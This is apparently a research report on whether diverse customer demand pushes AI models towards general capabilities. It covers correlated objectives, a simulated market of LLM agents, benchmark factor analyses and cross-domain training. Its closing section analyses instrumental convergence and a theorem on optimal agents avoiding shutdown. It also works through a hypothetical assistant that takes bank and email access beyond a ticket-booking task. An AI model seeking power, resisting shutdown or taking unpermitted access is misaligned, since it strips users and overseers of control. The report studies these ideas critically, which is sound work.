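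Correlation matters more when there are more objectives. For twenty objectives, the probability is still 9.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, against about 0.0002 per cent with none. Pinasco and colleagues show that for any positive correlation ρ, the probability falls roughly as m^(1−1/ρ), where m is the number of objectives, whereas under independence it halves with each objective added. Real objectives would not all be equally correlated, but *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026), a computer-science paper, proves a minimum probability that holds for any pattern of correlations. For ten objectives correlated at 0.5, this minimum is 2.6 per cent, which is far below the exact 18 per cent but 13 times the figure for independent objectives.

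Buyers whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 agree a good deal. In the vector model, if two candidate models differ at random in all their traits, the correlation between two buyers' verdicts is a²/(1 + a²), where a is the strength of the shared component relative to individual taste. The correlation is 0.5 when the two are equally strong (a = 1). When a is 0.3, the correlation is only 0.08, and ten buyers all prefer the same candidate in about 1 per cent of comparisons. A hundred buyers all do so in less than one comparison in a million.

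Purchases, however, do not require unanimity. A developer that makes its model better for 90 customers and slightly worse for ten will usually gain revenue. Money adds up across buyers, so the market resembles a weighted sum, which Allmendinger and colleagues describe as a common way to turn many objectives into one. A weighted sum can rank any two candidates, however many objectives there are. In the market of 100 buyers with a at 0.3, the buyers almost never agree unanimously, but about 90 per cent of the time their summed pull favours the candidate that is better in the shared direction. A single buyer favours that candidate 59 per cent of the time.

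The dominance calculation applies more directly when a single unmet requirement can block a change. *DarwinX* keeps a new harness only if it still solves every task that earlier ones could. A developer that withdraws an old model and moves every customer to its successor may face a similar constraint, because anyone whose software relied on the old behaviour may complain. In both cases, more varied requirements mean fewer acceptable changes. Developers can reduce the problem by continuing to sell the old model.

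The calculation also assumes that candidates are random, but developers choose what to build, and a larger training run may improve a model on most tasks at once. Two buyers who care about entirely different tasks would then agree about which model is better. Whether buyers agree therefore depends on how AI systems work as well as on what buyers want.

### What buyers reward and what they get

Biologists distinguish a pull towards a trait from movement towards it, though this report has so far treated them as the same. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) separates natural selection, which has immediate effects within a generation, from the evolutionary response, the genetic change from one generation to the next. The response depends on the available genetic variation.

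Breeders predict the response with an equation. For a single trait, the change in the average equals the trait's heritable variance, G, multiplied by the selection gradient, β. The gradient is the slope of the line that relates success to the trait. It equals the covariance in Price's equation divided by the variance of the trait. As *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* sets out, the same equation works for several traits at once:

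response = G × β

Here β is a list with one gradient for each trait, and G is a table, or matrix. Its diagonal holds the heritable variance of each trait, and the other entries hold the covariances, which show how far two traits are inherited together. For two traits the equation expands to:

change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* divides a trait's change into a direct response, which comes from the trait's own selection gradient, and an indirect response, which comes from selection on other traits. Traits that change together in this way are called correlated traits.

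A classroom exercise by Orive (2018) shows how large the indirect response can be. A herd of cows gives milk with 3.3 per cent protein and 3.4 per cent fat, and the genetic correlation between the two is 0.55. The farmer breeds only from cows whose protein content averages 0.675 percentage points above the herd's. With Orive's heritabilities, protein in the next generation rises to about 3.8 per cent and fat to about 3.75 per cent, although the farmer did not select for fat.

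The same mechanism can push a trait in one direction even when everyone who selects on it wants the opposite. Teaching notes from the University of Connecticut describe insects in which a larger thorax improved survival, other things being equal. Overall, selection still worked against large thoraxes, because insects that had them also tended to have large wings, and selection against large wings was strong.

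For AI, the nearest counterpart of G is how traits vary together among the versions that developers can build and pass on. Suppose that accuracy and cheapness each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.8, because accurate models tend to do more computation. If buyers reward both equally, with gradients of 1, each improves by only 0.2. If the gradient for accuracy is 0.5 instead, cheapness improves by 0.6 and accuracy falls by 0.3. Accuracy falls even though every buyer would prefer a more accurate model, so shared demand for a capability doesn't guarantee that it improves.

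Demands for different tasks add up when performance on those tasks covaries positively. If 100 buyers each want a model to improve at a different task, the gradient for each task, averaged over the buyers, is 0.01. If the tasks are unrelated, each improves by 0.01. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of just 0.1, each improves by 0.109, almost eleven times as much, because it also gains a little from the selection on the other 99. The models then improve in a common direction even though the buyers share no objective. The strength of such correlations among real AI abilities has to be measured.

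The equation has limits even in biology. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note that it covers only measured traits. If buyers reward something that no test captures, an analyst may credit the selection to a trait that merely accompanies it. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* adds that the usual form assumes genotypes are normally distributed. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, a study of red deer on the island of Rum, suggests that leaving out correlated traits may partly explain why predictions for wild populations so often fail. The equation is harder still to apply to AI developers, because research can change G itself. For example, a new method that makes accurate models cheaper to run weakens the conflict between accuracy and low running cost.

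### Two small markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested correlated traits in AI directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up markets of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem, which required multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

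Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. The other imposed no fines but charged one unit per token. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation. Nobody told the agents, or the model that rewrote the prompts, what the market rewarded, and the agents received no feedback, so they could not have worked out a strategy to suit the market.

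The two markets began about equally harsh. With 37 per cent of answers correct, an average agent in the accuracy market lost about 215 units a round, while an average agent in the token market lost about 209. They then moved in opposite directions:

| Average over ten runs | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market: correct answers | 37% | 94% |
| Accuracy market: tokens per answer | 312 | 443 |
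| Token market: correct answers | 37% | 10% |
| Token market: tokens per answer | 309 | 160 |
| No selection: correct answers | 38% | 67% |
| No selection: tokens per answer | 310 | 383 |

The prompts that survived in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. Those that survived in the token market included instructions to give no reasoning, and one began "You are a silent calculator". The token market never penalized wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed there because Claude needs to write out its working to get such sums right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was nearly the same within each market, so the link came from the model and not from the selection.

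The rows without selection come from a control in which the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. The control therefore estimates the second term of Price's equation, the change between parent and offspring. Accuracy rose in the control too, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, but with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. By comparing the markets with this control, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute the final accuracy in both markets and the fall in token use to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

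The experiment is good evidence that a market can change an AI trait nobody pays for, but much weaker evidence about what real customers would do. It used one model and one kind of problem, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose the difficulty so that accuracy could rise or fall. Few buyers would keep paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times in ten, although, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, buyers in some fields cannot or do not check the answers.

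The paper leaves the case closest to a real market, in which agents pay for both mistakes and tokens, to future work, but its final averages allow a rough guess. If a market charged one unit per token and also fined agents for wrong answers, a typical agent from the accuracy market would pay more for tokens and less in fines than a typical agent from the token market. The two would do equally well at a fine of about 337 units per wrong answer, and a higher fine would favor the agent from the accuracy market.

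That suggests mixed demand might produce a tipping point, where a modest change in what buyers care about reverses the direction of selection. But this guess is based on comparing only two kinds of agent. Selection under both charges might produce prompts that get most answers right in far fewer tokens, and then the conflict between buyers who want accuracy and those who want economy would be smaller than the correlation of 0.82 implies.

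### Goals that keep changing

Developers also face demands that change over time, as new customers arrive and old ones find new uses. These changes could slow progress by wasting work towards earlier goals. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) uses computer simulations to test whether changing goals slow evolution.

In one series of simulations, a population of digital genomes encoded logic circuits, which turn true or false inputs into a true or false output. A typical goal was to output "true" when exactly one of the inputs x and y was true and exactly one of the inputs w and z was true. This goal stayed fixed in some runs, while in others it alternated every 20 generations with a second goal that changed the "and" joining the two conditions to "or". The researchers counted how many generations a random starting population took to produce a perfect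 circuit.

Populations with the changing goal reached a solution much faster, and the advantage grew with task difficulty. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that the speed-up rose roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took ten times as long had about five times the speed-up.

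The goals' shared subtasks were essential. Both versions required checking x against y and w against z. Under changing goals, the circuits developed a separate module for each subtask and a third to combine the results, so switching from "and" to "or" meant rewiring only the third. When the goals changed at random and shared no subtasks, the populations usually became "confused", in the researchers' term, and rarely evolved any faster. The Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals* quotes Kashtan comparing the circuits' goals to those of living things, which must eat, avoid being eaten and reproduce in every environment, though the details and combination of these tasks vary.

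The 2009 paper uses a simpler system to explain the speed-up. The system's first output equals p times one input plus q times another, and evolution adjusts p and q. Under goal A, inputs of 1 and 1 should give 1, so any pair with p + q = 1 works. The system reaches such a pair quickly, then moves slowly towards p = q = ½, because the model includes a small penalty for large values and this pair has the smallest penalty of those that meet the goal. Under goal B, inputs of 1 and −1 should give 1, which requires p − q = 1. The pair p = q = ½ fails completely under this goal, since it gives 0.

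Only the solution p = 1, q = 0 satisfies both goals. As the goals alternate, the system moves towards the solutions of A, then towards those of B, and soon reaches the one they share. Each goal rules out solutions that satisfy only the other.

Buyers in a market have many different goals at the same time, and the model covers that case too. Kashtan and colleagues show that if two goals alternate very quickly, one can average the fitness over both. The same calculation applies to a market in which some buyers want A and others want B. The proportions hardly matter unless one goal takes up nearly all of the time, so even a fairly small group of buyers could steer the system away from a narrow solution.

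This result supports the concentration argument more strongly than the vector model does, because variety makes the system find the shared parts sooner. In the vector model, varied demand left the push towards the shared component unchanged. Related simulations in *Facilitated Variation* suggest a lasting benefit too. Genomes that evolved under goals of this kind kept information about past goals, which prepared them for new goals that were related to the old ones.

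Other research on changing environments is more mixed. AMOLF's *Change accelerates stalled evolution* describes a finding by Sander Tans's group at the Dutch institute that a variable environment can restart evolution that has stalled because no single mutation helps. AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025) covers a newer study in which change can do either. Nick Cheney, a computer scientist on that study, compares it to efforts to build general AI systems that keep learning as their tasks change. Such systems still struggle to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

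The simulations use small circuits and simple equations, and they measure how fast a solution appears, not how much pressure buyers exert. Applying the results to AI assumes that customers' tasks break down into shared parts. Writing subtitles and reconciling accounts may both require a model to follow instructions and keep track of details, but the simulations cannot show how much of each job those parts make up.

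General solutions were also less efficient than specialized ones. The modular circuit for the "and" and "or" goals used 11 components, while the circuit that evolved for the "and" goal alone used 10. In the simple equation, the solution that works for both goals carries twice the penalty of the specialized one. When the goal stopped varying, the system drifted back to the specialized solution. Similarly, if a developer came to depend on a single large customer, or on many customers with the same task, its most profitable model might no longer be the most general one.

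## Do AI capabilities improve together or have to be bought one by one?

If better coding always brought better translation, a software firm and a subtitling company would be paying for the same improvement. Even weak correlations between abilities greatly strengthen the combined effect of many separate demands, so the strength of those correlations matters. Researchers have looked for them by comparing the scores of released models and by training a model on one subject and testing it on others.

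### Reducing many scores to one

Principal component analysis looks for the direction along which models differ most. Suppose four models take two tests:

| Model | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 |

The average is 50 on both tests. On a graph of coding scores against maths scores, A and D lie on the diagonal where the two scores are equal, and B and C lie slightly to either side. That diagonal is the first component, which ranks the models by overall ability, with D at the top, B and C tied in the middle, and A at the bottom. The second component is at right angles to the first and separates C, which is better at coding, from B, which is better at maths.

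The models' squared distances from the average add up to 4,000. Of this, 3,600 lies along the first component and 400 along the second, so the first component holds 90 per cent of the variance. The correlation between the two tests is 0.8. For K tests that all correlate equally, at r, the rule is:

first component's share = r + (1 − r)/K

Test scores have a general factor if one component accounts for much of their variance and every test counts positively towards it. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, after finding that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, attributes 40 to 60 per cent of the variance among people to this factor.

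The pattern is at least as strong in AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests (its method note says 15). The median correlation between rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that the first component explained about half the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance.

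These figures are closer than they look, because some are correlations and others are shares of variance. The rule above roughly converts one into the other. If 17 tests all correlated at 0.73, the first component would hold about 75 per cent of the variance, the same as in the study of 156 models. Only Epoch's result differs much. Its first component holds half the variance, which corresponds to a typical correlation of a little under 0.5.

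The choice of tests and models is a more likely reason for this gap than the difference in method. Epoch's component analysis kept only benchmarks created since 2023, including unusual tasks such as answering questions about videos, operating a computer and building a factory in the game *Factorio*. Epoch also estimated many missing scores from similar cases. The difference in method does not explain the gap, because Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis, which excludes the variation specific to each test before estimating a common factor and so normally makes that factor's share slightly smaller.

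The correlation between two tests also rises with the range of ability among the models sampled. Suppose models' general ability has a variance of V, and each test adds independent variation with a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is then V/(V + 1). If the sample runs from very weak to very strong models and V is 9, the correlation is 0.9. If it contains only recent, similar models and V is 1, the correlation is 0.5, even though the abilities are connected in the same way in both samples. Epoch's set of 17 benchmarks includes one with scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch warns that models so far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test.

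Epoch also condenses the common dimension into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88 per cent. Every model and benchmark is on the same scale, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

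The index cannot prove that a general factor exists, because the equation assumes one. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture a model's abilities and that they chose it for simplicity. They consider the equation's errors weak evidence that developers aim at different abilities. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse on the coding test.

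### Two worlds with the same scores

Epoch offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises this ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models can have many unrelated abilities, and developers must work on each one separately, which they do because customers demand many abilities.

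A contingent world and a deep world can produce the same benchmark table. Suppose three developers have research budgets of 10, 20 and 30 units. In a contingent world with ten unrelated abilities, each developer divides its budget evenly, so the first developer's model scores 1 on all ten tests, the second's scores 2 and the third's scores 3. Every pair of tests correlates perfectly and the first component explains all the variance, even though improving one ability did not improve any other. In a deep world, developers that spent 1, 2 and 3 units on the one underlying ability would produce the same scores.

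Suppose an eleventh group of customers arrives with a new task. If they bring no extra money, a contingent developer that serves them has less to spend on the other ten groups, while a deep developer already serves all eleven. If they do bring money, it pays only for work on their own task in the contingent world, but it improves the model for everyone in the deep world. The same varied demand therefore splits a developer's spending across separate tasks in the contingent world and concentrates it on shared improvements in the deep world.

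The matrix G in the breeder's equation describes what else changes when developers build one capability rather than another. Correlations between benchmarks reflect what developers chose to build, so they cannot substitute for G.

Epoch AI gives a historical example of each possibility. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go far better than any person but could do nothing else. But early language models, trained simply to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialized programs on many language tasks at once.

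Epoch's own data contain a hint that AI capabilities have to be developed one by one. After the general component, Epoch found a second one, which it named "Claudiness". Models score higher on it if they do well on benchmarks for office work, operating a computer or playing *Factorio*, and lower if they do well on tests of vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, a market in which it takes most of the spending on Vercel's service, but this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

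This is only slight evidence, as Epoch acknowledges, because the second component is barely stronger than random data would produce. Epoch suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be better evidence, since a developer whose models' capabilities improved together would have less need to buy separate data for each industry. But data bought for one industry might still improve the models' performance in many others.

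Epoch proposes testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as expected in the deep world. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. These results are hard to interpret because ten models are very few and outsiders cannot tell what the models were trained on.

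### Is the general factor getting weaker?

To look for changes over time, Krakauer divided 22 models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using benchmarks for general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
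| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to every laboratory following the same recipe of larger models and more data. He attributes the fall to specialization, as developers tuned models for code, gave them tools, or trained them to reason at length before answering. If he is right, developers have begun to build different kinds of systems, and the general factor is becoming a worse predictor of what any one customer will get.

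The fall to 64 per cent is very weak evidence because the last period has only four models. Four models can differ from their average in at most three independent directions. The first component must therefore account for at least a third of the variance even if the abilities are unrelated, and by chance it will usually account for well over a third. Krakauer says he cannot run a significance test on so few models and calls the second dimension suggestive.

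Krakauer has slightly better evidence from seven models in each of the two middle periods. With a graduate-level science benchmark added to the other four, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer argues that this fall must be real, because models released within six months of one another have had little time to improve together. But the earlier period lasted about a year, twice as long as the later one, so its models had more time to improve together. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the periods, and scores close to the maximum leave less general variation to find. Krakauer's tests found a general factor in each period, but he did not test whether the fall was larger than chance would produce.

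He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. When he removed it from the scores of 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is an arithmetic effect of removing the factor, which leaves each model's scores above or below its own overall level. These differences must roughly cancel out, so a model that is above its level on one test must be below it on others. With five tests that count about equally, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs between abilities. The individual correlations are more informative than the average, because competition maths still went with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests two groups of related skills.

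Several things could produce a general factor without a general ability. Later models are better at almost everything, so any sample that covers several years will show strong correlations between abilities. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, but all ten correlations stayed positive. Most of the pattern therefore remains after accounting for release dates. Shared training data is harder to correct for. Developers use overlapping collections of internet text, so two abilities may be correlated because models learn both from the same pages. Developers also aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks, whereas few people spend years preparing for an intelligence test.

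The computing power used in training probably explains much of what remains. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families, none of which had yet received the further training that turns such models into assistants. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and within each family it rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. His statistical model, which treats size separately, has no dominant factor and predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

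That finding undermines the general factor as a measure of intelligence, but it supports the view that customers' varied demands can improve AI capabilities together. If a bigger training run raises most scores at once, revenue from any customer can pay for an improvement that nearly every customer will notice. Developers then have something that works like the single ability of the deep world, whether or not such an ability exists. But its effects reach only as far as the training data, so a customer whose task hardly appears in those data may gain very little.

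### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments can test more directly whether capabilities improve together or separately by training a model for one ability and measuring how its others change. Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds of answer that passed more likely.

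Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese open-weight model, on 5,000 problems from a single subject. One subject was logic, in the form of puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The others were maths, science and a mixture of other puzzles. Each copy then took tests in all four subjects. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

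| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any subject improved the model's maths, and logic problems helped almost as much as maths problems did. But the model did well on logic only after training on logic problems, when it scored 98 per cent, compared with no more than 33 per cent after training on anything else. Similarly, it scored 29 per cent on puzzles after puzzle training and at most 6 per cent otherwise.

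Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already been trained on a great deal of maths before the experiment, so further training of any kind brought that knowledge out, whereas it had seen few puzzles of the other sorts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for a larger experiment, which used 3,000 problems from each of six subjects and two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The models improved at maths, code and science when trained on other subjects. They improved much at logic, reading tables and predicting what a program will do only when trained on problems of the same kind. In maths and code, training on other subjects helped considerably more with easier tests than with hard contest problems.

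Some of the apparent transfer may come from learning how to give an answer. Yang and colleagues tested science with GPQA, which normally offers four choices, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model began at about 10 per cent, and must often have failed to give an answer that the checker could read. After maths or logic training it scored about 20 per cent, still worse than guessing, so those gains do not show that it learned any science. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards raised maths scores, which makes an improvement after logic training weak evidence that logic taught the model any maths. They tried to reduce this problem by training until scores levelled off, and they found the same pattern in the larger model, which followed instructions better from the start.

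Other experiments disagree about how far skills spread:

- In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic tasks raised a small model's scores by 29 per cent in algebra and 22 per cent in geometry. Training on games raised algebra by 22 per cent even though the model remained poor at the games.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that one set of logic puzzles brought a model's maths score close to that of a version already tuned to follow instructions. But training on a single set of puzzles often made its coding worse.
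- *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) finds that maths training improves coding and coding training improves maths.
- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that maths training hardly improves coding or science, and that it lowers larger models' scores on logic puzzles.

The last result is a warning against assuming that skills will simply spread more widely as models grow.

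Whether capabilities improve together also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model improved at other tasks after reinforcement learning on 47,000 maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, often made models worse at tasks that do not need reasoning. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes the gains outside maths as limited even with reinforcement learning, and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that earlier fine-tuning had damaged. A developer that switches from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning may therefore do less harm to the abilities its other customers use, but add few new ones.

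Ways of working may transfer between subjects more easily than subject knowledge does. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes agents that could write and run code while solving problems. Their training covered only maths, but they also used code effectively on other kinds of reasoning task.

### What one customer's gain costs another

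A contingent world would be much worse for varied demand if improving one ability damaged the others. In these experiments, whether it did depended on how the researchers combined the subjects. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent. When they taught maths first, its science score reached 40.8 per cent, slightly higher than with science alone. A developer that trained a model for one group of customers and then for another could lose much of what it had built for the first.

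Cheng and colleagues mostly avoided such losses by training one model on all six subjects at once. It matched the specialist in each subject, and sometimes beat it, with little sign of interference. They caution that this may not hold with more subjects.

Their results for full-scale models show that a model trained mainly on one subject can do badly on others. Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained on a mix of subjects, scored 45 per cent on zebra puzzles, which ask a solver to work out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Two models of the same size that other groups had trained mainly on maths scored about 1 per cent. But one of those models beat the mixed one on a hard maths contest, by 47.5 to 34.9 per cent. The groups used different data and training settings, so subject mix may not be the only cause of these differences.

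Meeting demand for excellence in one subject can also make a model worse for other customers. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on maths problems of all levels and another mainly on hard ones. Training mainly on hard problems raised the score on the contest from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent but lowered the score on a simple coding test from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent. A mathematician would probably prefer the second copy, while someone who needs a short script would prefer the first.

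In these results, almost any further practice improves a model's performance in subjects its general training already covers. Developers have to train the model separately for other subjects. Customers with common needs therefore benefit from one another's demand more than customers with unusual needs do. But Yang and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues' largest had 32 billion, and neither group trained on more than about 92,000 problems. Commercial developers train larger models on far more material, so the subjects that need separate training may be different for them.

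### Do more tasks force a common solution?

Varied demand might make abilities more closely connected. A model turns each input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a pattern of numbers called an internal representation. In their 2024 paper "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis," Huh and colleagues argued that each task rules out some representations, so fewer work for many tasks than for a few. Models that must do many tasks should therefore end up with similar representations.

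The same logic applies to the simple equation that Kashtan and colleagues studied, since only one pair of numbers satisfied both goals. If AI models behave this way, customers with different tasks push developers towards representations that work for all those tasks. A contingent world would then become deeper as the range of customers grew.

However, the equation had only two numbers to adjust, so both goals had to share them, while a network with billions of parameters may have room for separate solutions. Even if different models develop similar representations, a skill learned for one task would not necessarily carry over to another.

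Researchers also disagree about whether representations become more alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the measures by comparing real models with randomly shuffled data. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity no longer rose much with model size after this correction. Larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them. For example, two models might both place "wolf" next to "dog" but disagree about how close the two are.

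*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself may have removed the trend. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the highest similarity score, and correcting that score can hide a real increase. The paper concludes that overall convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the networks' shared design rather than from anything they learned. The trained models were also similar mainly in the stages that take in a problem, and not in the subsequent reasoning that most customers are paying for.

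*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence in models' representations would not show that the models had discovered a single underlying reality. This objection matters less for the effects of demand, because a shared representation could help many customers even if it did not match reality.

Comparing released models cannot settle whether the number of tasks matters, because larger models have usually learned more tasks from more data. A better test would vary the number of tasks and keep the model's size and other training the same. The mixed training by Cheng and colleagues comes fairly close. Their model trained on all six subjects mostly matched the specialists, but it should have clearly beaten them if every added subject pushed it towards a better shared representation.

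## Which skills help with almost any customer's goal?

The concentration argument depends on instrumental skills, such as planning and gathering information, that should be useful whatever a buyer wants. The idea comes from an older debate about what AI systems might do to achieve their own goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a similar list and argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means, because they would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". This claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

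An AI system can be good at using such means without having an instrumental drive, which is a system's own tendency to seek means such as resources or continued operation. A locksmith's ability to open any lock is a skill, and customers would recommend the locksmith for it. Secretly copying every customer's key in case it proves useful is closer to a drive, and customers who found out would report it to the police.

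### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back. The left door leads to a single outcome, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose any of three others. If the reward for each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome is behind the right door three times in four. With k outcomes on the right, the probability is k/(k + 1), which is 99 per cent when k is 99. An agent that always heads for its best outcome will therefore usually go right, even without a built-in preference for keeping its options open.

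Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this reasoning into a theorem that does not need independent rewards. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and 18 of those put the largest reward behind the right-hand door. More generally, if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many orders favour the first action as favour the second.

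Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a position from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3. Being switched off is usually a dead end, so for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid it. In the video game *Pac-Man*, such an agent would usually avoid the ghosts even if its rewards had nothing to do with the game's score.

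The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of what comes next.
- The agent behaves optimally, always choosing the actions that earn it the most reward.
- The larger set of options contains a match for every option in the smaller one.
- "Most" reward functions means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with every arrangement counting equally.

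Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to trained systems, which are rarely optimal, but leave showing this to later work. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some arrangements far more likely than others.

### Customers in place of random goals

Customers' goals are not distributed at random. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a train ticket. The assistant could use the login it was given, buy the ticket and stop, or it could first get into the customer's bank and email accounts, which would allow it to do any of three other things. If rewards were assigned at random to these four outcomes, the best one would require the extra access 75 per cent of the time. But if 95 customers in 100 want only the ticket, the extra access suits just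 5 per cent of them.

Customers may also object to how an assistant reaches an outcome they like. Suppose rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers deduct an amount c from every outcome that requires the extra access. The right door is then better with probability

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

A deduction of 0.25 lowers this to about 50 per cent, and one of 0.5 lowers it to 27 per cent. A moderate dislike of assistants that take access without permission is therefore enough to cancel the advantage of having three outcomes instead of one.

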